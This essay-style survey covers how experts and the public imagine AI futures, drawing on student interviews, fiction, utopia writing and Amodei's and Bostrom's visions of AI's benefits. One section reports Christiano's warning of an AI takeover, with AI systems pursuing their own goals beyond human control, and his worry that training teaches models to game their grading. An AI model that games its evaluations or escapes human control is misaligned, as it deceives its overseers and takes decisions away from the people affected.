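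Like chess, mathematics lets a computer check quickly and with certainty whether an attempt has succeeded. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that has a definite test. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at tasks such as forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. Tests of those tasks are slower and messier, so the Riemann proof is little evidence of how well AI could do them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, holds that both predictions are already false or soon will be. It also argues that AI could have gradual effects at first and still not be continuous with past technologies.

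Yudkowsky adds that attempts to make better AI are among the things people can test. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. They conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. A year later, Sacher and colleagues treated it as a real possibility that could speed up progress further. Narayanan and Kapoor would still reply that a more capable AI cannot change hospital regulations by itself.

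*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) sets out where people who see AI as a normal technology agree with the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. Both sides expected AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks by about 2028 but still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. AI could therefore produce impressive results in mathematics while making slow progress in an insurance office.

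But dates like these are easy to get wrong. In the reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. That miss is a reason to treat any date for a new capability as uncertain, but it doesn't discredit other forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor's is mainly about how fast society changes.

There is some evidence that a narrow picture of the future could explain why these experts expect so little so soon. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which people still have jobs and spend more and more of their work controlling AI, which is modest compared with a post-work future. They also refuse to look further ahead. They write that somebody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

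Clarke, though, would not have called Narayanan and Kapoor's view a failure of imagination. He accused Comte of ruling out discoveries that nobody could foresee, but they expect such discoveries and decline to guess what they will be. A vivid description of life at 150 would not answer their argument, because they could agree that it sounds wonderful and still ask how long the drug trials would take.

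### Experts who expect enormous change and fear it

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened his 2026 Hinton Lectures with this claim and called it his most important sentence. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, invited him to give the lectures, which the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists for three evenings in Toronto, from 9 to 11 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano puts the risk for the coming year alone at about 10%.

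Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, much as humans do now. Even the US president would be no more able to stop them than a private citizen is to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. His worry begins with training, which rewards AI models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton gave a similar warning at the lectures, saying that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

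These are opinions, and another expert could look at the same evidence and arrive at a much lower number. But Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he is not a distant critic of the industry. His view is also very different from the scepticism that the imagination thesis describes, because he thinks AI may soon be powerful enough to run the world. Such an AI could presumably also transform medicine, but he doubts whether humans would still be in charge of what it did.

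The lectures don't describe how he or Hinton pictures a good outcome, so they may have only a vague idea of the benefits, and a clearer one might make them somewhat less worried. But at least two of the people who did most to spread this fear have pictured good outcomes at length, so their fear doesn't come from seeing nothing to hope for in AI. Bostrom, who warned about AI in *Superintelligence*, also wrote *Deep Utopia*. Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote a long series of essays on what would make a future worth living in.

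Two writers who have spent decades on the far future aren't typical. They show that someone can imagine the benefits in detail and still be very afraid, but this leaves open whether imagining the benefits tends to reduce fear in other people. It might even increase fear, since someone who expects a magnificent future has more to lose.

A survey suggests that Bostrom and Yudkowsky are not so unusual in combining the two. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). About 68 percent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Among those who leaned towards bad outcomes, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good ones. AI was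 far weaker then than it is now, so the numbers are a poor guide to current opinion. They do show that many pessimists in the field had considered good outcomes and thought them less likely than bad ones.

### Can experts picture a good future?

Experts who expect large benefits from AI may still find them hard to describe. The World Economic Forum ran workshops on good economic futures with advanced AI, and *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2021) reports that participants struggled to say what such a future would be like. This suggests that a good future is hard to imagine, since the participants had come to do that and had time to think. But each of them may instead have imagined a future that the others disliked. They would then have disagreed about what makes a future good, and more imagination might only add to the disagreement.

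In its account of the interviews with Claude users, Anthropic writes that public conversation about AI also largely lacks a vision of what "AI going well" would mean. This is an odd complaint from one of the few organisations with the money and audience to offer such a vision, although the interviews were partly an attempt to do so.

Three computer scientists, Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh (2025), criticise experts' imagination in *AI for Just Work*. They call the AI research community's vision "largely a monoculture" built around replacing humans and raising productivity, and argue that researchers constantly discuss how to build AI but seldom discuss why. They cite an analysis of 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, which found that the papers emphasised performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty. They argue that researchers consider justice, democracy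 and sustainability only later, if at all, as ways to repair harm already done.

Jin and colleagues then respond to the usual arguments for this vision. One is that AI will free people from toil by replacing them at work. They answer that replacing workers has historically meant giving their work to others with lower pay and less power, and that AI still depends on a great deal of hidden human labour. Another is that higher productivity will make everyone prosperous. Drawing on economists' work, they reply that this has happened only when technology created new tasks for people and workers had enough bargaining power to claim a share, and nothing in AI guarantees either condition.

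Jin and colleagues' evidence about what researchers imagine is weaker than their argument about work. Highly cited papers show what reviewers and other researchers reward, and a scientist who writes about efficiency to get published may have much larger hopes in private. Jin and colleagues partly allow for this, since they criticise the community's shared vision, not each member's. They also cite the AI Impacts survey as a sign that the field aims to replace human workers. But that survey mainly asked researchers when machines would be able to do people's jobs, and researchers can expect this without aiming for it.

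If Jin and colleagues are right, experts and the public share a narrow picture of AI because companies and journalists get many of their ideas about it from the people who build it. As a remedy, they propose "AI for just work", which starts from the dignity and bargaining power of workers, and they try it out on the generation of medical images. It doesn't promise what enthusiasts usually have in mind, such as living to 150 or acquiring new mental capacities, but the bus driver might find it more attractive.

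## Why are bad AI futures easier to imagine than good ones?

Participants in the World Economic Forum's workshops struggled to describe a good economic future with advanced AI. Students in Budapest had similar trouble with good futures, but most could describe a bad one straight away. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap", and their definition attributes it to dystopian stories, especially science fiction. Their interviews show the difference fairly clearly, but the cause is much harder to establish.

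### Sixty students in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter's team interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23. None studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or worked in IT. Thirty interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and thirty between October 2024 and February 2025. The interviewers asked each student to imagine one bad and one good long-term future with AI and robots, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student actually expected to happen.

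The students imagined bad futures easily. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another described everything in flames, people fighting robots, and a machine dictatorship with the survivors in smaller civilisations, then added that this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. Another simply answered "Like the Matrix!", and about a third of the students used a title as shorthand in this way.

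Most students became brief or vague when they described good futures. They hoped that AI would cure diseases or take over dangerous jobs, but few could say much about what life would then be like. The most common theme by far was "ease": homes that respond to voice commands, and robots that cook, clean and wash the dishes. Only a few students mentioned a film as a model for a good future, and the films were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. These are odd choices, since in *Elysium*, for example, the rich live on a space station and leave everybody else on a ruined Earth.

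More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Fewer said the good one was easier, some because they wanted to stay optimistic. Vicsek and Pinter suspect that some of these students were mistaken about themselves.

These interviews are better evidence of a narrow picture of AI's benefits than most surveys. The students had no list of options to choose from, were imagining a future decades away, and were free to ignore what was likely, yet many still talked about housework. But the interviewers asked about robots as well as AI, which probably brought films to mind. Vicsek and Pinter also compared how vividly each student described the two futures, but they report only an overall impression, without scores.

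Another problem with treating the gap as a difference in imagination is that the student who said "Like the Matrix!" was remembering a future other people had imagined for a film. She might also have struggled to invent a bad future from nothing. Vicsek and Pinter come close to this view, concluding that the students were willing to imagine better futures but had no ready-made plots to work with.

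### Imagining the worst without expecting it

Most of the students did not expect the disasters they described. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Students typically thought that films contain some truth but exaggerate it enormously. They tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away and thought them improbable even then. They considered moderately good futures, with robots helping in everyday life, more achievable.

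These students could picture a war against machines most vividly, but they were more inclined to expect help with the dishes. This complicates the imagination thesis, because it shows that an imagination gap doesn't automatically make people pessimistic. Vicsek and Pinter also didn't measure how sceptical each student was about AI, so we can't tell whether the students with the largest gap were the most sceptical.

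A few students found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like the plot of a film, in which case dystopian fiction would make some people less worried than they should be.

British adults seem to have taken one of the bad futures more seriously. In the survey by Cave and colleagues, 30 percent thought it likely that AI would enable computers to become "more powerful than us", and 16 percent thought it unlikely. But that statement describes something much milder than a city in flames, and someone could agree with it just because computers can beat people at chess.

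Vicsek and Pinter think the gap mainly affects politics. They argue that people who can't describe a good future with AI can't debate which one they want, so public discussion is limited to preventing harm. One student similarly said that without positive utopias "we just keep going blindly" and adapt to whatever technology arrives. The argument is plausible, and it is why some organisations run workshops and story contests about better futures, but the interviews didn't test it.

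The second round of interviews suggests that experience can partly replace fiction as a source of expectations about AI. In 2021 and 2022, several students said they had only used something like Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI, so they relied heavily on films. By 2024, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator. They referred less to films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI. The earlier students often assumed that AI would not be truly creative for a long time, if ever, while some of the later ones worried that it was already taking over artists' work.

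Using AI gave the later students more material for good futures as well, but these futures still resembled the present with better software. The experience reassured some students, who thought ChatGPT showed how exaggerated the films were, but others wondered what would come next if a machine could already talk so fluently.

Each round had only 30 interviews, so small differences between the rounds could be due to chance. The students were also young, educated and living in a capital city, and they had probably seen more dystopian films than older people. Vicsek and Pinter say that their results can't be generalised statistically, and nobody knows whether older or less educated people would give similar answers. A similar study in another country might well produce similar results, because the interviews included no specifically Hungarian science fiction, only Western films that people watch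 in many other countries.

### Why stories need trouble

One explanation is that stories need conflict. A Budapest student said that bad futures offer more potential for drama than a future in which everyone is happy and satisfied. Writers therefore depict many more bad futures than good ones, and audiences remember them.

The standard plot about AI predates the computer. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, traces it to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which humanoid workers rebel against their human masters. The play introduced the word "robot", which comes from a Slavic word for forced labour. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have much the same plot.

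Even optimistic writers need something to go wrong in their stories. Isaac Asimov invented laws to stop his fictional robots from harming people, and many of his stories are about how those laws fail or conflict. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the researcher Kanta Dihal calls the laws "a storytelling device" and finds it "slightly terrifying" that a US Navy report referred to them.

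The novelist and historian Ada Palmer gives a related reason in her conversation with Liu and Erkers. She says imagined futures so often contain empires because empires are easy to write about. A few characters hold all the power, so their choices have enormous, dramatic consequences. She thinks it is much harder to write a novel about a republic with 52 interlocking political offices, or about the European Union. If she is right, fiction tends to leave out futures in which power is widely shared, which many people would probably regard as the good ones.

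Palmer also thinks that people look to the past and the future more when they feel they are living through a crisis. Technologists prefer periods they associate with disruptive inventions, such as the Renaissance and the nineteenth century, and the nineteenth century was an age of empire. Liu adds that people use history to justify power. Someone who describes a change as inevitable can present himself as an agent of history, so he doesn't have to explain why he chose it. On Liu's account, imagined futures of empire are common partly because they suit the people who expect to be in charge.

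Palmer and Liu offer opinions about culture and don't measure what readers take from it. But one of Palmer's examples shows how uneven imagination can be. The fourteenth-century poet Petrarch thought war would be easier to defeat than plague, but people have since made more progress against plague. Medical progress now seems easier to imagine than social progress. Most people can easily imagine a cure for cancer, but new ways of living together rarely appear in surveys of what they hope AI will bring.

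The need for conflict explains why films are gloomy better than it explains why people struggle to imagine good futures, since people can picture a pleasant afternoon without a plot. But an afternoon is only a small part of a future society, and the students who described voice-controlled homes had imagined something similarly small.

### Does fiction make people afraid?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks that fiction has made people afraid of AI. In *The Unpredicted*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he says that hundreds of stories and films predicted AI and nearly all of them portrayed it as a disaster. He thinks people are wary because "this is the only picture of it they have ever seen". He contrasts AI with the internet, which science fiction largely failed to predict and which people embraced more readily.

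Kelly exaggerates how uniform the stories are. Goode lists several friendly machines, including the android Data in *Star Trek* and the robot in *WALL-E*. But a story with a friendly robot can still show a bad future. One of the Budapest students gave *WALL-E* as an example, because its people sit around all day with nothing useful to do.

The comparison with the internet is also weak because the two technologies differ in many other ways. For example, people didn't expect the internet to be cleverer than its users. People also feared thinking machines well before *The Terminator*. Oxford University Press (2018) quotes newspapers from the 1940s which warned that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products" and that the machines would make many essential workers redundant. When a pilot version of Alan Turing's ACE computer went on display, the press found it "pretty nearly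 as frightening as the atom bomb". The journalists may have known *R.U.R.* or *Frankenstein*, so fiction could still have influenced them, but these reports show that the fear didn't depend on Hollywood's best-known robots.

Old films such as *The Terminator* also can't easily explain recent changes in opinion. According to the Gallup survey, Americans became more favourable toward AI for two years and then less favourable. The films could help to explain why people were uneasy to begin with, but something else must have made them more uneasy lately.

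The best evidence against Kelly comes from research on other technologies. *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008) reports on 20 focus groups in England and Wales, in which 133 participants discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology. The participants named more than 40 books and films. If fiction were the main cause of fear, the technology they associated most closely with fiction should have worried them most.

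Participants worried least about nanotechnology, even though it was the subject most closely tied to science fiction and, for some people, fiction was the only source they could think of. They worried most about GM crops but could hardly name a story about them. When a facilitator pressed one group for examples, somebody suggested *Jack and the Beanstalk*. Participants objected to GM food because large companies were profiting from it, nobody had asked the public, and they wanted to know what they were eating.

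People also used the films more critically than scientists tend to fear. Some mentioned "Frankenstein foods" only to make fun of the idea. One woman laughed at a novel's killer nanobots for struggling to get into a car when they could have gone through the keyhole. Only one of the 20 groups seriously confused fiction with fact. When other participants thought a fictional danger was worth worrying about, they usually pointed to real cases to support the worry, such as the thalidomide scandal or the nuclear bomb.

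Hughes and Kitzinger found that people took the hopes in science fiction more seriously than the fears. Several pointed out that *Star Trek* had mobile phones before they existed in real life, and expected other inventions to follow. They had hopeful fiction to draw on, unlike most of the Budapest students, but they mostly hoped for better medicine and easier travel. Hughes and Kitzinger remark that "problems of parking loomed large".

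This study is limited as evidence about AI because it compares only three technologies, which differ in much more than the number of films about them, and because people like to present themselves as too sensible to be influenced by films. AI also doesn't fit the pattern, since there is plenty of frightening fiction about it and plenty of people are worried. Hughes and Kitzinger show that a technology can feature in science fiction without causing fear, and vice versa, but they don't show that science fiction has no effect on how people feel about AI.

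Their findings and the Budapest interviews are more compatible than they first appear, because a person can know that *The Terminator* is exaggerated and still have no other picture of the distant future.

### Hopes with a fear attached

Perhaps good futures are hard to imagine because they turn into bad ones when people think about them. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines. It identified four main hopes and matched each with a fear that depends on much the same technology. For example, a machine that can do all your work can also make you redundant. Whether the hope or the fear comes true depends largely on who is in control.

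Cave and colleagues based their British survey on these pairs, but showed respondents the eight statements separately and in random order. The table gives the share who had heard of each idea and the shares who were excited or concerned by it.

| Hope | Heard of it | Excited / concerned | Matching fear | Heard of it | Excited / concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living forever | 19% | 25% / 21% | Becoming more machine than human | 13% | 8% / 38% |
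| An easier daily life | 53% | 29% / 13% | Machines replacing the need for people | 55% | 8% / 51% |
| AI as the perfect friend | 16% | 11% / 30% | Preferring AI to people | 20% | 8% / 51% |
| Smarter weapons for our military | 30% | 17% / 34% | Computers more powerful than us | 44% | 7% / 45% |

The hopes were about as familiar as the fears. Only in the last pair was the fear much more familiar than the hope, and smarter weapons are an unusual sort of hope. These results count against Kelly's claim that people have only ever seen one picture of AI. However, Vicsek and Pinter's argument is about stories, and someone can have heard the idea that AI will make life easier without ever coming across a story about it.

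The statement about the perfect friend described one who is always there to listen and "ready to meet our every desire". It mentioned no drawback, yet nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited. Cave and colleagues infer that respondents saw the bad future behind the good one. If so, these people didn't lack imagination, because they could picture what might follow from having such a friend, such as losing their human ones. But respondents weren't asked for reasons, and some may just have found the idea creepy.

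### Hell is easier than Heaven

Bad events also tend to hold people's attention more than equally good ones, which psychologists call negativity bias. This could make bad futures easier to picture on any subject. Vicsek and Pinter asked the students to imagine good and bad futures only for AI and robots, so we can't tell how much this bias contributes. If the students had also found it easier to describe a terrible future for farming than a wonderful one, the gap would have less to do with AI than it appears to. The focus groups suggest that negativity bias isn't the whole explanation, since people remembered many positive images of nanotechnology.

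George Orwell noticed the same imbalance in much older writing. In "Can Socialists Be Happy?", published in *Tribune* under the name John Freeman (1943), he observed that writers have often described Hell in minute and convincing detail, whereas their Heaven is usually a vague place of gold, precious stones and endless hymns. Preachers could terrify a congregation with Hell, but they relied on words like "bliss" to describe Heaven, without saying what the bliss consisted of.

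Orwell thought good futures are hard to imagine because people can describe happiness only by contrast. The Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* seem happy because they are poor and, at Christmas, have enough to eat for once. The utopias of H. G. Wells abolish war, dirt, disease and overwork, but Orwell doubted that anyone would want to live in them. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

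That comparison fits the surveys surprisingly well. A cure for cancer and an end to tedious work would both stop a pain that people already know, so the contrast is obvious and the benefit is easy to imagine. New mental capacities don't relieve any familiar pain. If Orwell is right, they should be among the hardest benefits to picture, and they are largely missing from people's answers. But Orwell relied on novels, poems and his own taste, and some readers would be delighted to live in a Wellsian garden suburb.

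### What happens when a utopia gets details

Holden Karnofsky argues in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that detailed utopias nearly always sound dull, homogeneous or alien. They sound dull because they contain no struggle, and homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of life, so readers imagine everybody being made to live that way. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that no description can include.

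Hardly anyone would object to a good future described abstractly, in which machines do the work that people would rather not do, and everyone is healthy, has enough money and spends the day as they choose. A more detailed description might include a former bus driver who is 90 but has the body of a man of 40, and whose old bus now drives itself. He spends Tuesday morning building model boats and then has lunch with his neighbours in a shared hall. An AI that has known him for thirty years arranged the lunches because it noticed that he was lonely.

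| Detail | Objections it invites |
|---|---|
| He is 90 with the body of a man of 40 | Does anybody still die? Where do the young live? |
| His bus drives itself | He liked driving it. Who owns the buses now? |
| He builds model boats | Is that all he does? |
| He eats in a shared hall | What if he can't stand his neighbours? |
| The AI noticed that he was lonely | Who else knows? Can he switch it off? |

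All these details are consistent with the abstract version, which nobody minded. Removing them doesn't help much. If the writer takes out the shared hall, somebody else will complain that people now live alone with their machines.

Readers who complain about the model boats are treating one man's Tuesday as a rule for everyone, and the writer can answer them by pointing out that the man's neighbour climbs mountains. But questions about who owns the buses and who sees the AI's records would matter in any real version of this future. A reader who liked the abstract description and dislikes the detailed one may have learned what that future involves.

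A detailed utopia can lose readers because people disagree about whether they would like features such as communal lunches. Nearly everyone agrees that being hunted by robots would be bad, so a writer can add detail like this to a dystopia without losing readers. This agreement is probably a large part of why bad futures are easier to share.

Karnofsky's own example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community whose members work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Each sentence of the summary he read sounded like an improvement on present life, yet he found himself picturing fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. The picture got worse when he learned that the community raises children communally and frowns on saying thank you.

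In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports testing descriptions of utopias on several hundred people in an online survey. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale, and the highest-rated one emphasised freedom and included little about daily life. Single features did much better. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and an end to discrimination by race or gender all scored 4.5 or more. Like the cure for toothache in Orwell's comparison, these features would remove suffering, but they don't describe how people would spend their days.

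A concrete utopia is easier to picture than an abstract one, but it puts off many more people. In *Utopia links*, for instance, Karnofsky recommends a story that he expects to sound like a utopia to some readers and a dystopia to others.

Karnofsky concludes that good futures are hard to describe, not that they are impossible. He thinks today's world is probably much better than the world of a thousand years ago, but that a description of it might have horrified people then. People got here gradually and could reject some changes along the way, whereas in a utopia they would have to accept everything at once. That is a good reason not to dismiss a future just because it sounds strange. But the same argument could defend any utopia, including a bad one. A community where nobody may say thank you sounds oppressive, and it might be oppressive to live in.

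## What could advanced AI offer beyond medicine and productivity?

Amodei thinks most people underestimate how radical AI's benefits could be, so his account should include much that the public hasn't considered. *Machines of Loving Grace* covers five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning. He describes what could happen in the five to ten years after advanced AI arrives if everything goes right, leaving aside whether it will arrive. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

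### The compressed century

Amodei's central prediction is that such AI could give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He calls this the "compressed 21st century" and argues for it in four steps:

1. A few discoveries drive most progress in biology. About one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, may account for more than half of it.
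2. These discoveries depend more on talent than on luck or money. The same few researchers often make several of them, and many could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general.
3. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI researchers could pursue them at once.
4. AI could therefore make them at least ten times as often.

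The second step relies on hindsight. People remember the overlooked clue about CRISPR because it turned out to matter, but not the clues that would have led nowhere. AI systems doing research would not know in advance which clues mattered, although they could follow up far more of them than humans can.

Amodei limits his estimate to a tenfold increase because intelligence can't remove every obstacle. Cells take time to grow. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Physical laws make some things impossible, and human laws, habits and governments change slowly. He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a year, because some experiments have to follow others.

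Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades, would put most weight on the human obstacles. Amodei replies that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. The COVID vaccines worked well, and regulators approved them in nine months. He also thinks people generally use new medicines once they exist, and guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

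| Area | Medicine, growth and services | Larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | Prevention of nearly all infectious disease, 95% less cancer | Lifespans of 150, control over one's own body |
| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness | Better mental abilities, more moments of joy and insight |
| Poverty | Economic growth of up to 20% a year in poor countries, better crops | None |
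| Peace and government | Easier access to public services | Fairer courts, help for citizens in finding common ground |
| Work and meaning | Higher productivity for a time | Life without required work |

Most of the essay and nearly all of its numbers concern the middle column. Amodei calls his ideas about government vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian", and he thinks nobody has yet pictured an economy after paid work well. He has much the same difficulty as the students in Budapest, who could name diseases for AI to cure but not say what life would then be like. He expects some readers to find his future "pretty tame", but he thinks that is good because a society can absorb only so much change at once.

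### Living to 150

Amodei bases his case for doubling the human lifespan mostly on a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, so another century of progress might double it again. He adds that some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and that some turtles live for 200 years.

The trend is weaker evidence than it seems. As Amodei acknowledges, most of the earlier gain came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, which does nothing to slow ageing. The longest recorded lifespan is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

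AI would have to discover treatments for ageing itself. It would also have to find reliable signs of ageing in the body, so that researchers could tell fairly quickly whether a drug was working instead of waiting decades to see how long people lived. Even if a treatment succeeded within ten years, nobody would have reached 150 by then, so a lifespan of that length would still be unproven. Amodei also mentions "escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds years to people's lives faster than they live them, but he says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

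A healthy life of 150 years would differ from a present-day life in more than length. Someone could train as a surgeon at 70 and know her great-great-grandchildren as adults. Her marriage might last 120 years, or people might stop expecting marriage to be lifelong.

### New senses and feelings

Drugs such as caffeine already make people more alert, and Amodei expects AI to find many better ones. He also expects it to find other ways to change how the brain works, as researchers already do when they make a neuron fire by shining light on it. He starts with modest improvements, such as helping people who are quick to anger or have trouble concentrating. He also observes that many people have had extraordinary moments of love, beauty or inspiration, and that these vary greatly between people and can sometimes be brought on by drugs. He infers that such moments could fill a much larger part of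 everyone's life.

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) asks the reader to imagine a world without music, and then to be thankful for the ability to appreciate music rather than for the lyre. He suggests there may be other "harmonies" that humans can't perceive because they lack the right faculty.

The proposals to make bliss more common and to create new emotions need different evidence. A person who has been blissfully happy once has shown that a human brain can produce the feeling, so producing it more often is at least a sensible research goal. Nobody has shown that a human brain can produce an emotion no human has ever had. The best precedent is evolution, which gave humans capacities for music, mathematics and jokes that other apes have only slightly or not at all. That makes further capacities plausible, but it doesn't show how to build one or whether it would be pleasant.

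The risks are also greater than with most medicine. Bostrom warns that because all emotions have a function, removing suffering carelessly may damage what makes good feelings possible. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a summary of his essays on what makes a future worth living in, recommends changing people's surroundings before their minds, and making small changes to minds before large ones.

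### Minds in software

A digital mind would run on a computer instead of a brain. It might be an upload (a working copy of a particular person's brain) or a new being that was never human. If it were conscious, it could live very differently from us. It might keep backups in case of accidents, choose its surroundings freely, or think a hundred times faster than a person.

In principle, engineers would make an upload by recording a brain's structure and activity in enough detail to reproduce them in software. Amodei thinks this is almost certainly possible but probably more than ten years beyond the arrival of advanced AI, so he leaves it out of his forecast. Even if engineers succeeded, the upload might behave exactly like the original person but feel nothing. If it did feel something, it might still be a new person with the original's memories. No known experiment would settle either question.

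Bostrom includes "possible artificial persons" among the beings who might live in utopia. If they count, the benefits of AI might go largely to minds that don't exist yet. That could matter enormously morally, but the bus driver could fairly ask how he would benefit.

### Life without required work

Amodei expects people to keep their jobs for a while even after AI outperforms them at most tasks. If AI can do 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent becomes more valuable and people spend all their time on it. Eventually, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that people can no longer rely on the remaining tasks for work. They would then need some other source of income. He mentions a large universal basic income, and an economy run by AI systems that share out resources among humans, but he isn't confident in either.

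The technical part of this benefit may be easier to achieve than the political part. Machines that do all the work would create enough wealth for everyone to live well, but whoever owned the machines would have to share it. Amodei finds this economic problem harder than how people would find meaning without jobs. He points out that people already enjoy unpaid activities such as swimming, playing video games and talking to friends, and that most of them don't mind that somebody else is better at these things.

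### Friendship, art and self-government

Social benefits are the least developed part of this literature. Yudkowsky makes one of the more specific suggestions, that a better society might restore some of the advantages of living in small groups. Our ancestors lived in bands of around 50 people, where a person had some real influence over the group's decisions and a fair chance of being the best at something. Today people compare themselves with billions of others, and almost nobody personally knows the president. AI would presumably make such small communities practical, since 50 people can't staff a hospital by themselves.

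Yudkowsky is wary of using AI itself as company. He advises against offering people artificially perfect romantic partners, because dealing with other humans is among the most complex things people do, and life without it would be simpler and poorer. Many of the British respondents who were concerned about AI as the perfect friend may have had a similar worry.

Amodei hopes that AI could improve self-government by helping courts apply vague legal standards more consistently, because it can make broad judgements in a repeatable way. It could also look for compromises among citizens and help them get every service they are legally entitled to. But he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace. The same technology can improve propaganda and surveillance, so people would have to fight for a good outcome.

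Most ideas about new kinds of art depend on people gaining senses or emotions that they now lack. Artists could then make works for such people, but nobody can say much about these works in advance.

### Bostrom's space of possible lives

Bostrom gives a more general reason to expect large benefits in his essay "Transhumanist Values". It concerns modes of existence, meaning ways of being alive and aware that depend on a being's lifespan, body, mind and relationships. The argument runs roughly as follows:

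1. Human biology restricts how long people live, what they can perceive and understand, and how they can feel.
2. The modes of existence that physics allows are far more varied than those open to humans, just as human life includes much that is closed to chimpanzees.
3. Some of the modes beyond human reach may be extremely valuable.
4. Technology could open some of them to us, so we have reason to explore them.

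Bostrom argues that something can be valuable to people who don't want it and can't conceive of it. He uses the philosopher David Lewis's dispositional theory of value, which holds that something is valuable to you if you would want to want it, provided you were fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. A man who has never heard music may have no desire for it, but music is still valuable to him if he would want to care about it once he knew it well. Similarly, some of our own values might lie in lives we can't yet imagine.

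*Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up* (Bostrom, 2008) argues that some "posthuman" modes of existence would be very worthwhile, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for human beings. This argument is the strongest philosophical support for the idea that people's picture of AI's benefits is too narrow. It also implies that enthusiasts have a narrow picture, since human brains limit their imagination too.

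The third step is a weak claim, so it is easy to accept. Such a large space probably contains some excellent lives, but it probably also contains appalling ones, including forms of suffering that no human brain could produce, and we can't tell from its size how common either kind is. Explorers would need some way to recognise a bad life before they were stuck in it. Bostrom's argument gives people a reason to keep the option of exploring, but much less reason to hurry.

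Lewis's theory is also harder to apply to stranger lives. The man who discovers music remains much the same person, but someone fully acquainted with life as a mind the size of a planet might have to change so much that we could learn little from her wishes about what is good for the person she was before.

Bostrom suspects that people sometimes defend the present state of the world only because they are used to it. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of Bostrom's later book of the same name, quotes a thought experiment in which an advanced civilisation arrives on Earth and decides that its top priority is to preserve the natural ecosystem, including its human killers. Hardly anyone would welcome that decision, so the example works well against preserving everything natural, but a person can object to killers and still want to keep a human body and mind.

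### A letter from a possible future

*Letter from Utopia* is written as a letter to a present-day human from a being the reader might one day become. It asks for three transformations: secure life against ageing and death, expand the mind's abilities, and increase well-being. The being can't describe its own life in human terms, so it asks readers to remember their best moment, perhaps of love, inspiration or triumph among friends. It says that moment is no closer to life in utopia than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun.

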